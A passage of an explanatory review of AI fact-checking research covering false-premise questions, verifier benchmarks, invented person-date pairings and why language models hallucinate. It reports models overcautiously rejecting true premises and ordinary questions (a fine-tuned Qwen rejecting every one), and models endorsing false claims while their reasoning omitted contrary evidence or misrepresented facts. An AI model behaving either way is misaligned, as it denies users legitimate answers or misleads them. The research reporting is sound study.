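| False detail that isn't in the source | The asteroid was Bennu. |
| Altered fact | The spacecraft "will return" the samples, although it already has. |
| Facts wrongly combined | The research was groundbreaking, although the source says this of the mission. |

All four models most often missed details that were true but unsupported by the source. To test whether the models' own knowledge was responsible, annotators replaced these details with similar but false ones, such as a different British city for a protest that took place in London. The source didn't support the replacements either, but the check caught 88.1% of them. The models had apparently been judging whether a detail was true instead of whether the source contained it.

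The models also reported errors that weren't there. In a sample of 100 false alarms per model, two mistakes were the most common. The model either failed to draw a conclusion that followed directly from the source or reported that the summary had left something out, although the prompt had told it to check only the claims in the summary.

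## Questions that assume something false

The systems described so far check what a text asserts, but a question can also take a false claim for granted. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" Einstein's only Nobel Prize was in physics, so anyone who answers with a year accepts a false claim.

Linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*, and an untrue one is a *false premise*. Denying a sentence leaves its presuppositions in place. "Einstein's chemistry prize came in 1921" and "Einstein's chemistry prize did not come in 1921" contradict each other, but both presuppose that he won a chemistry prize.

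Suppose a user asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and a model replies that he won the prize for 1921 and received it in 1922. A checker that extracts atomic claims from this reply might get only that Einstein won a Nobel Prize for 1921 and that he received it in 1922. Any good biography supports both claims, so the reply passes even though the user still believes that Einstein won a prize for chemistry.

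The extractor could also read the question and write out the full claim, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1921." The verifier would then have the right claim to test, but a biography that mentions only the physics prize neither supports nor contradicts it. Refuting it would require a complete list of chemistry laureates.

### Extracting and checking the premise

The usual remedy is to test the premise before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, describe a method that Najoung Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021:

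1. A language model lists what the question presupposes. For the Einstein question, the main item is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry."
2. A verifier checks each item, usually against retrieved passages.
3. If every item passes, the model answers the question. If an item fails, the model corrects it and responds on the corrected basis.

Later methods vary the steps. One starts by turning the question into a statement, which makes its assumptions easier to list. Another, PreWoMe, has the model write feedback on the question and a short guideline for responding to it before answering.

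An error in the second step carries through to the answer. Wang and colleagues prompted the answering model with the verdict stated as fact and an instruction to correct the false assumption. If the verifier has rejected a true premise, the answering model is likely to "correct" it.

### Benchmarks with more false premises than usual

Early test questions, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" from FalseQA (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), were easy for people. Shafiei and colleagues report that recent models also handle them easily.

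Two other benchmarks from 2023 use real questions. CREPE (Yu, Min and colleagues) takes them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One question asks how power plants store electric current, which they don't do. (QA)² (Kim, Htut and colleagues) uses search engine queries such as "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", although the ship was built in Belfast. Shafiei and colleagues object that some of the premises in (QA)² could become true later. For example, one query asks when a season of a television series is coming to a streaming service, so a checker would need to know when the user asked.

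Researchers have also generated false-premise questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. KG-FPQ (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is one example. Syn-QA² (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024) replaces one end of a true link, which produced "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Each false question in Syn-QA² has a true counterpart.

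A test needs questions with true premises as well as false ones, because otherwise a system that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on false premises and often ignored how their methods handle ordinary questions. Many benchmarks also contain a much higher share of false premises than real conversations do.

### The trade-off

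Wang and colleagues tested existing methods on both kinds of question, using CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth. A language model wrote the Cancer-Myth questions from 994 myths about cancer, and physicians then verified the questions. Wang and colleagues ran the methods on Google's Gemini-3-Flash and four smaller open models, and varied the amount of evidence.

Gemini-3-Flash also scored the answers from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, an answer scored 5 if it identified and explained the mistake, and 1 if it reinforced or ignored the mistake. For an ordinary question, an answer scored 5 if it raised no objection, and 1 if it wrongly called the premise false.

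The table shows how often Gemini's answers got the top score on Cancer-Myth. Unless the row mentions web search, the model had no outside evidence.

| Method | False premise fully corrected | Ordinary question answered without objection |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| Extract and check | 57% | 63% |
| PreWoMe | 87% | 55% |
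| Ask whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Ask the same, with web search | 28% | 99% |
| Use a prompt tuned only on false premises | 97% | 21% |

The methods that caught the most false premises also objected most often to ordinary questions. When asked whether a question contained a false assumption, the model rejected nearly every question. With web search, it rejected almost none, and its results were similar to those from answering directly. Search made the model less likely to object, but not much better at distinguishing questions with false assumptions from ordinary ones.

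The tuned prompts came from a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. Given only questions with false premises, it produced a prompt that led Gemini to treat ordinary questions as suspect too. Given both kinds, it produced a prompt that raised the share of full corrections from 29% to 50% and lost only 4 points on ordinary questions.

The size of the trade-off depends on the benchmark. On (QA)², giving Gemini all the available passages and using PreWoMe raised the share of full corrections from 85% to 92%, but the share of ordinary questions answered without objection fell from 99% to 96%. On Syn-QA², extract-and-check without passages raised full corrections from 76% to 93%, but the share of ordinary questions that Gemini flatly rejected rose from 8% to 26%. On CREPE, the same method left full corrections at 70% and still lost 7 points on ordinary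 questions.

Fine-tuning gave the most extreme result. After training on Cancer-Myth, the open model Qwen2.5-7B flatly rejected every ordinary question in the test. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its ordinary questions, so Wang and colleagues took the ordinary training examples from a set of science questions. Qwen could therefore have learned that any question about cancer needs a correction. The results on CREPE fit this explanation. Its ordinary and false-premise training questions came from the same forum, and the fine-tuned model answered 92% of ordinary questions without objection. But it fully corrected only 13% of the false premises, down from 20% before fine-tuning.

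Wang and colleagues estimated performance in normal use by averaging the two scores, with a weight of 13% for false-premise questions and 87% for ordinary ones. They conclude that answering directly is the best method, but its lead can be very small. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's published scores give a weighted average of about 4.65 both for answering directly and for the prompt tuned on both kinds of question.

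The scoring also favours answering directly. An answer to an ordinary question gets full marks if it doesn't challenge the premise, even if the answer is wrong. A model that never objects is therefore almost certain to do well on 87% of the weighted score. The measure shows how often a method objects needlessly, but it is a poor guide to the overall quality of the answers.

The judge seems reasonably reliable on three of the benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues compared its scores with those of three graduate students. They left Cancer-Myth out of that comparison because it requires medical knowledge.

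### Rejecting what cannot be proved

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the checking step alone. They gave verifiers a correct list of presuppositions so that extraction mistakes couldn't affect the results. The verifiers included MiniCheck, the small trained model that labels both contradicted and unmentioned claims "unsupported".

| Verifier and evidence | Benchmark | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
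|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, four passages | Syn-QA² | 96.7% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | Syn-QA² | 95.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no passages | Syn-QA² | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, four passages | Syn-QA² | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, web search | Syn-QA² | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no passages | Cancer-Myth | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, web search | Cancer-Myth | 96.0% | 31.0% |
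| Qwen2.5-7B, all passages | Cancer-Myth | 100% | 6.9% |

A verifier that called everything false would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth. Qwen came close to that on Cancer-Myth. MiniCheck's 96.7% on Syn-QA² is misleading on its own, because MiniCheck also rejected about 60% of the true presuppositions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the verifiers reject presuppositions they can't prove. The instructions probably contribute to this, because the fact-checking prompt calls for one word, "true" or "false", and a language model therefore can't report that the passages are inconclusive. MiniCheck has no "inconclusive" verdict either. When the reference doesn't address a presupposition, these verifiers must still give one of the two verdicts, and they usually give "false".

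Gemini's results on Syn-QA² support this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested it with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to the share of true presuppositions Gemini accepted when it had no passages (74.0% without reasoning and 71.7% with it) or when it could search the web (76.3% and 76.0%). But when Gemini had four passages from Wikipedia, reasoning reduced the share from 67.7% to 53.0%. If the passages often left out the relevant fact, closer analysis of them would lead the model to accept fewer true presuppositions. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the passages contained the fact, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

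Gemini accepted only a third of the true presuppositions on Cancer-Myth when it had no passages, so passages that don't mention a presupposition can't fully explain why it fails to accept true ones. Models can also be biased towards rejection when they rely on memory alone. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, labelled most true FEVEROUS claims false without seeing any evidence.

Some of the presuppositions labeled true for Cancer-Myth may be false. One of the researchers wrote them out from the benchmark's ordinary questions and assumed they were true, without having a medical expert check each one. In one question, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist strongly recommends ending the pregnancy, then asks about surrogacy agencies. The annotation generalizes this to the presupposition that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment.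 But many patients can have treatment while pregnant, and studies haven't shown that ending the pregnancy improves survival. A verifier could reasonably reject the general statement and would be marked wrong for it, so the 31% probably makes Gemini look worse than it is. Syn-QA² takes its true presuppositions from a database, so its labels are less open to this objection.

A third verdict would help when the reference neither supports nor contradicts a premise. The system could then answer the question and note that it couldn't confirm the premise, correcting only premises that the reference contradicts. This would prevent it from wrongly correcting many true premises, but it would also leave more false ones uncorrected.

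### How often a rejection is right

Even a fairly accurate verifier can be wrong in most of its rejections if false premises are rare. To estimate how rare they are, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13% of them.

Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one presupposition, 130 of which are false, and the verifier performs as well as Gemini did with web search on Syn-QA². It would correctly reject about 122 of the false presuppositions (93.7%) and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones (23.7%).

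| | False premise | True premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 122 | 206 | 328 |
| Accepted | 8 | 664 | 672 |
| **Total** | **130** | **870** | **1,000** |

Only 122 of the 328 rejections are right, or about 37%. In general, if p is the share of questions with a false premise, f the share of false premises the verifier rejects and t the share of true premises it accepts, then

share of rejections that are right = pf ÷ [pf + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

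MiniCheck catches 96.7% of false premises but accepts only 40.3% of true ones, so about 19% of its rejections in this example would be right. A verifier that catches 93.7% of false premises would have to accept about 98.4% of true ones for nine in ten of its rejections to be right. Acceptances are much more reliable, since about 99% of the premises that Gemini accepts in this example are true.

The calculation is simplified because many questions have more than one presupposition, and the verifier can reject a question over any of them. If a question has two true presuppositions and the verifier's errors are independent, it accepts both only 58% of the time (0.763 × 0.763). If every question had two presuppositions, and each false-premise question had one that was false, the share of rejections that are correct would fall to about 25%. The calculation also assumes that the verifier is as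 accurate on real questions as on generated ones, but real mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than, for example, the claim that Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

The 13% figure is uncertain. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone allows a range of roughly 8% to 21%, which would mean that between 26% and 51% of Gemini's rejections were correct. The annotators disagreed on 15 of the 100 labels, more than the 13 questions they found to have false premises. They also discarded questions they couldn't label without special expertise, which may have removed some of the least obvious false premises.

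Wang and colleagues note that WildChat may not represent fields such as medicine and law, where users know less and false premises may be more common. In CREPE, where a quarter of the questions contain a false premise, about 57% of Gemini's rejections would be correct. The evidence was also limited, because the retrieval system searched only Wikipedia and the sources supplied with each benchmark, and only Gemini could search the web. With better sources, the open models might accept more true premises.

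### Premises that take several steps to check

One fact is enough to expose the false assumption in the Einstein question, but Shafiei and colleagues built MultiHoax from questions that need at least two. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg event at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati, an Iranian archer, first carried it in 2016. No Iranian won the 125 kg event that year, although Hassan Yazdani won gold in the 74 kg class.

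To check the premise, a system has to identify the year and then look up the results. If it extracts the premise without working out the year, it gets "An Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg event when Nemati first carried the flag." A search for this could find pages about Nemati and pages about wrestling but none that mention both, which wouldn't be enough to check the premise. Once the system has the year, the list of medallists shows that the premise is false, because the event's only gold medallist was a Turkish wrestler.

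The wrong answers are believable. Yazdani is one of the choices, and a checker that tested only whether he won a wrestling gold in 2016 would return "supported".

MultiHoax contains 700 questions with false premises about seven countries, including Iran, China and France. A Claude model drafted them from Wikipedia, and human reviewers selected and often rewrote them. Each question has three believable wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which counts as correct because the premise is false. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose this option for 46% of questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro for 29% and GPT-4o for 23%. Three smaller open models chose it for 5% to 19%.

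"I do not know" can also mean that the model cannot answer a valid question, so Shafiei and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it. Claude attributed its choice to a false premise 23% of the time, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 25%. These figures seem to be shares of the "I do not know" answers, because GPT-4o chose that option for fewer than 25% of the questions. If so, Claude identified the false premise in only about 11% of all questions.

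These models are almost two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark also has no questions with true premises, so we can't tell whether a model that scores higher has learned to check premises or only to choose "I do not know" more often.

### Where newer models stand

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could give them a chance to notice a false premise. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each turned into five requests. The first was a neutral question, the second and third expressed tentative and then firm belief in the claim, and the last two asked for and then demanded an article supporting it.

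A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table shows how often the models disagreed with false claims and agreed with true ones, averaged over the five wordings. Each cell gives the figure without reasoning, then with it. For GPT-5 Mini, the two figures are for minimal and medium reasoning.

| Model | Disagreed with false claims | Agreed with true claims |
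|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

With reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. These figures include neutral responses, so the models didn't necessarily endorse every claim they failed to challenge. The last two wordings also ask for a one-sided article, so they partly measure how readily a model does what the user asks.

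A model's responses to true claims show whether it became better at telling true from false or only more sceptical. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims but also agreed with fewer true ones, a trade-off much like the one Wang and colleagues found. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim. So the trade-off is common but avoidable, at least when a model answers from memory and the judge accepts a neutral response as a third option.

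Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. In 43%, the model's reasoning selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Getting the model to act on its doubts may fix many of these failures.

The models in this experiment date from 2025. AI companies' own tests provide some evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes two tests of false premises. The first presents each premise in two forms, such as "Does X exist?" and "How is X usually applied?" A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times, so it fails if it can identify a falsehood when asked about it directly but accepts it when a question assumes it.

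Opus 4.8 scored higher on this test than any other Claude model compared, including Mythos Preview, which is generally more capable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Mythos Preview had beaten the other Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

In the second test, the user proposes a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem and sometimes presses the model to accept it. The model passes if it still reaches the right answer. Opus 4.8 did better than earlier Opus and Sonnet models but worse than Mythos Preview.

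The first test has the same weakness as MultiHoax. Anthropic doesn't describe a matching set of questions about things that do exist, so a model that always answered "that doesn't exist" would get a perfect score. The second test is harder to pass by rejecting every question, because the model also has to solve the problem.

Some later cards omit these tests. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has no false-premise test in its honesty section, and the contents pages for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list none either. All three cards include MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or an operator's instructions push it to. Sonnet 5 did so in 3.1% of cases, compared with 6.1% for Opus 4.8. But MASK only covers statements that a model already believes to be false, so it can't show whether a model would notice a false premise about something it knows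 nothing about.

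## Invented pairings of a real person and a date

A *person-date pairing* is a claim that ties a named person to an event at a stated time. The claim that Curie lectured in Prague in 1908 is a false pairing, although Curie, Prague and the year are all real. A list of chemistry laureates is enough to disprove the claim that Einstein won the chemistry prize, but there is no such list for checking the claim about Curie.

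Some false pairings are easy to catch. The table compares four about Curie, starting from the three-sentence reference about her birth, prizes and death.

| Claim | Verdict | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in 1865. | Refuted | Her year of birth, and that a person has only one |
| Curie lectured in Prague in 1936. | Refuted | Her year of death, and that the dead don't lecture |
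| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1908. | Refuted, but only with a complete list of laureates | Who won that prize in 1908 |
| Curie lectured in Prague in 1908. | Not enough information | Every lecture she gave that year |

Date of birth is single-valued and lecturing isn't, so even a record of a hundred lectures by Curie doesn't rule out another.

To show that a claim contradicts the supplied context, a checker needs a general rule, such as the rule that a person is born only once. No such rule excludes the claim that Curie, a physicist who was alive in 1908, lectured in Prague that year. References also rarely record what didn't happen, so a biography is unlikely to include a statement that she did not lecture there in 1908.

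A more precise claim is easier to refute. Curie gave her first lecture at the University of Paris on the afternoon of 5 November 1906, so she can't have lectured in Prague that afternoon. But this doesn't rule out the claim that she lectured in Prague in 1906.

### Judges with and without a reference

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) compared falsehoods that contradict a reference with falsehoods that the reference doesn't mention. They mainly asked whether people can trust a panel of cheap models when its members agree. The panel had three judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model), and it accepted a claim if at least two judges did.

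Each judge assessed each claim twice. It first decided whether the claim was factually correct, without a reference. It then decided whether the claim was fully consistent with a trusted reference. The only permitted answers were "true", for consistent, and "false", for contradicting the reference.

Zhou and Lin started from claims that FEVER labels as supported, and made three sets, each with 300 true and 300 false claims. In the first set, they changed a number, such as a year or a count. In the second, they swapped a name for a plausible alternative. In the third, they left the true claim intact and added one of 40 statements about numbers that a reader can tell are false without looking anything up. Such a statement might put 1950 before 1940. The table gives averages over ten random halves of each set.

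| How the claims became false | False claims accepted, no reference | False claims accepted, with reference | True claims accepted, no reference | True claims accepted, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 42.7% | 0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| Swapped name | 11.9% | 0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Added falsehood | 1.3% | 13.8% | 55.2% | 100% |

The reference removed every error in the first two sets. Without it, the judges often made the same mistakes as each other. All three accepted 58 of the 300 claims with changed numbers, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. One of these claims was that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013, two days after the date in the reference. Larger judges did no better on 190 false scientific claims. Without a reference, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 of them, and the small panel accepted 40.

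The third set gave the opposite result. The panel accepted 42 of the 300 false claims with references and only 4 without them. Zhou and Lin explain that the reference didn't mention the added falsehoods, so it didn't contradict them. A judge checking for conflicts with the reference can find none and answer "consistent", even though it would have rejected the claim as absurd without the reference.

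An earlier version of the paper reported an error rate of zero with references. Zhou and Lin had filled in the correct answers for that condition instead of running the judges, and had presented these simulated verdicts as real results. Their correction reports 1,800 actual verdicts, three for each of the 600 claims.

The added falsehoods had visible flaws, which may be why the judges still rejected 258 of them. An invented lecture has no visible flaw, so the 14% doesn't estimate how often judges would accept one. The experiment also included no true statements missing from the reference, so it can't show how many of those the judges would have rejected.

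One of the swapped names produced a false person-date pairing, "Steve Jobs's birth date is October 28, 1955." All three judges accepted it without a reference and rejected it when given the reference "Bill Gates's birth date is October 28, 1955". Zhou and Lin count the claim and the reference as contradictory, but two people can share a birthday, so the reference doesn't show that the claim is false. The judges were right to reject it, since Jobs was born on 24 February 1955. However, the same reasoning would lead them to reject a true claim about anyone else born on the same day as Gates.

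Another of their tests suggests that this is a real drawback. The judges assessed 190 true and 190 false scientific claims unaided, then rechecked the ones they had accepted against a reference. When the reference was the full abstract of the right paper, 50.5% of the true claims passed both checks. When it was sentences from a simple keyword search, which often missed the relevant evidence, 30% to 33% did. About 2% of the false claims passed in both cases. The judges seem to have rejected claims that the reference didn't cover, whether or not they were true.

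### How splitting hides a false pairing

A checking pipeline can lose a false pairing before the verifier sees it. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903." An extractor could split it into two atomic claims:

- Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903.

The three-sentence reference supports both, because Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, so the false sentence receives a full score. An invented lecture can pass in the same way if a longer biography mentions a visit to Prague, some lectures and something she did in 1908.

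Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, were the first to demonstrate the problem at scale, using people who share a name. They gave models five Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography. For "Dick Hanley", Llama-2-13B wrote about one man with the birth year of a swimmer of that name (1936) and the death year of an American football coach of that name (1970). Wikipedia supports every atomic claim, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced for model-written biographies.

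The remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all of the group's claims against that page alone. In the Hanley biography, either the claim about the birth or the one about the death then fails the check.

They collected 500 ambiguous names, with an average of 4.6 people per name on Wikipedia. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, using both methods. The last two columns show how many people each text seemed to describe and how many it actually drew on.

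| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked against one person | People the text seems to describe | People it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which earns a high score when the measure ignores whom the sentences describe. ChatGPT more often wrote separate biographies for separate people. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but showed only about half of Llama's drop in score, so it still missed many mixed-up facts.

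These models are old, and newer ones may confuse namesakes less often, but the flaw in the scoring doesn't depend on the model. D-FActScore fixes only part of the flaw. Both halves of the false claim about Curie's chemistry prize come from her own page, so grouping by person would still pass them. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that true facts can form a false claim in other ways, as in a sentence that gives the height of Mount Fuji as the reason for Tokyo's large population.

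A later paper, *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), looks at those other combinations using MontageLie, a set of texts in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is false. A language model wrote the texts from summaries of books and television episodes, where the order and causes of events matter.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the date attached to its fact. Their system turns a sentence into a core statement with three parts (subject, relation and object) and adds the time, place or other conditions as qualifiers. The sentence about Curie would become

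(Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), time: 1903

The verifier reads the whole claim at once and, if the reference doesn't support it, marks which part is wrong. For scoring, the core statement counts as one unit and each qualifier as another. The claim about Curie's prize would score one out of two, because she won it but in a different year. In *VERISCORE*, which also keeps dates inside the claim, the same claim would score zero.

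Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with two earlier systems on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, and the other two systems' scores differed by 8 to 10. But the human scores are shares of supported atomic facts, so a system gets no extra credit for catching a false combination. Testing that ability would require biographies with deliberately mispaired facts. Partial credit can also be too generous, since a biography full of real events with wrong dates would still score about 50%.

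### Why models produce these pairings

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell an unfamiliar word from the spelling of other words, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to have seen the date itself. The 364 wrong dates look as plausible in a sentence as the right one.

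The paper derives a minimum error rate from how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to use such facts to estimate how many others are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further birthdays drawn from the same source will belong to people who weren't in the sample.

Let N be the number of training examples, and s the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

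error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate is the share of wrong answers when questions about each person come up as often as they do in the training data. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in that data. It is usually small after the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate text.

For example, suppose there are 100 million examples, s is 0.20 and δ is zero. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model gets at least 18% of the answers wrong. With only a million examples, the third term rises to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the error rate will be at least 20%. They also show that some model with δ at zero has an error rate close to the minimum, so the bound can't be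 raised much when N is large.

The result doesn't make false answers inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it no longer imitates its training data. Later training could teach a model to decline when it should. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday at random scores better on average than declining to answer.

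One proposal is to tell the model that it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its confidence is above t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing a birthday at random loses almost nine on average. This removes the reason to guess, but it works only if the model can tell that it is guessing.

The theorem assumes one right answer per question, so it applies less directly to lectures than to birthdays, but the same reasoning suggests why a model would invent a lecture. Few texts give the dates and places of Curie's minor lectures, while sentences about physicists lecturing in European cities are common, so a model can learn the form of these sentences without learning which are true.

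Facts that appear only once in a huge training set are also harder to check, because most references probably omit them too. This may be why Wikipedia was enough to settle fewer of *LLMpedia*'s claims about remote subjects.

A model can also pair a real person with a wrong date by giving too little weight to the date. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked a small Mistral model who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but it gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he wasn't in office. They also asked for facts in both directions, such as who held a post in a given year and when that person held it. GPT-4 answered 31% of the first kind correctly, and it could also give the date for only about half of those. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

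### Questions about things that don't exist

When a model answers a question about something invented, every detail it gives is invented too. Jung and Gonen (2026) used this in *PhantomBench* to test models without a reference. They recombined parts of the names of real events, works, places and technical terms into new ones, such as "Delta Air train crash" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and kept the remaining 62,411.

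They asked whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it happened or began. Another model judged whether each response declined to answer. The table shows how often models failed to decline when asked about a sample of the invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
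| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS accepted only 4% of the inventions when asked directly whether they existed, but supplied a date for 38% when the question assumed they did. Llama's low rates are less impressive because it also declined relatively many questions about things that do exist.

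When Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models declined to answer, they found false information in 17% of them. Mistral-7B, for instance, replied that the Delta Air train crash wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

The models treated invented things much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare things, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. A model that is good at declining invented names may therefore be bad at answering about obscure real ones, because both are unfamiliar.

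*PhantomBench* contains no invented people and no real people paired with invented dates. Such pairings may be harder for a model to detect, since an unfamiliar name can be a sign that something is wrong, and Curie's name is among the most familiar in science. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often correctly declined to answer, probably because nothing matched the invented name. But a search for Curie, Prague and 1908 would return many pages about Curie, and the model would have to detect that none of them mentions the lecture.

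### What each remedy catches

The simplest remedy is to check whether a pairing is possible. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to label statements that a US president had done something in office, such as travelling by railway or joining a Zoom call, as possible or not possible. A statement counted as possible if the president's term ended in or after the first year anyone could do the activity. They left out doubtful cases, such as presidents who served between the invention of the telephone and its arrival in the White House.

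Reported accuracy ranges from 95.0% to 99.8%. The 95.0% may be a copying error, because the results for batches of ten statements, which include it and two lower figures, are identical to those from another experiment in the same paper. The results for batches of six and twenty range from 98.2% to 99.8%. Most presidents in the test served long before or long after the relevant invention, but some of the mistakes involved presidents who served close to it. For example, GPT-4.1 accepted that John Quincy Adams could have appeared in a photograph while president, although he left office in 1829, ten years before photography became practical.

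The other experiment tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if several presidents had all been alive at the same time, which is true if the last one was born before the first one died. For groups of four whose lives did overlap, it was right only 62% to 66% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for groups whose lives did not. It therefore tended to miss real overlaps, and a fact-checker with that tendency would refute true claims. A program with the dates of birth and death would make no such mistakes. Newer models probably make fewer of them. GPT-5 with medium reasoning put all 43 presidents in the test in order without an error, though Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman didn't give it the overlap questions.

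A perfect check of this kind would catch the 1936 lecture but still pass the 1908 one, because it shows only that an event could have happened. Invented dates are likely to pass if the model can roughly estimate when the person lived.

A complete chronology could refute the claim about the 1908 lecture, but complete records of lectures, letters or visits almost never exist. An incomplete chronology helps mainly with claims that give an exact date, like the one about the afternoon of 5 November 1906.

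Two checks, one with a reference and one without, catch different errors. Zhou and Lin tried accepting a claim only if the panel accepted it both times. This let through none of the claims with changed numbers and 0.9% of those with added falsehoods. But the panel accepted only 55% to 58% of the true claims in those two sets, because the small judges rejected the rest when they had no reference and relied on memory. Stronger judges would presumably reject fewer true claims, but even a strong model may have learned nothing about an obscure lecture.

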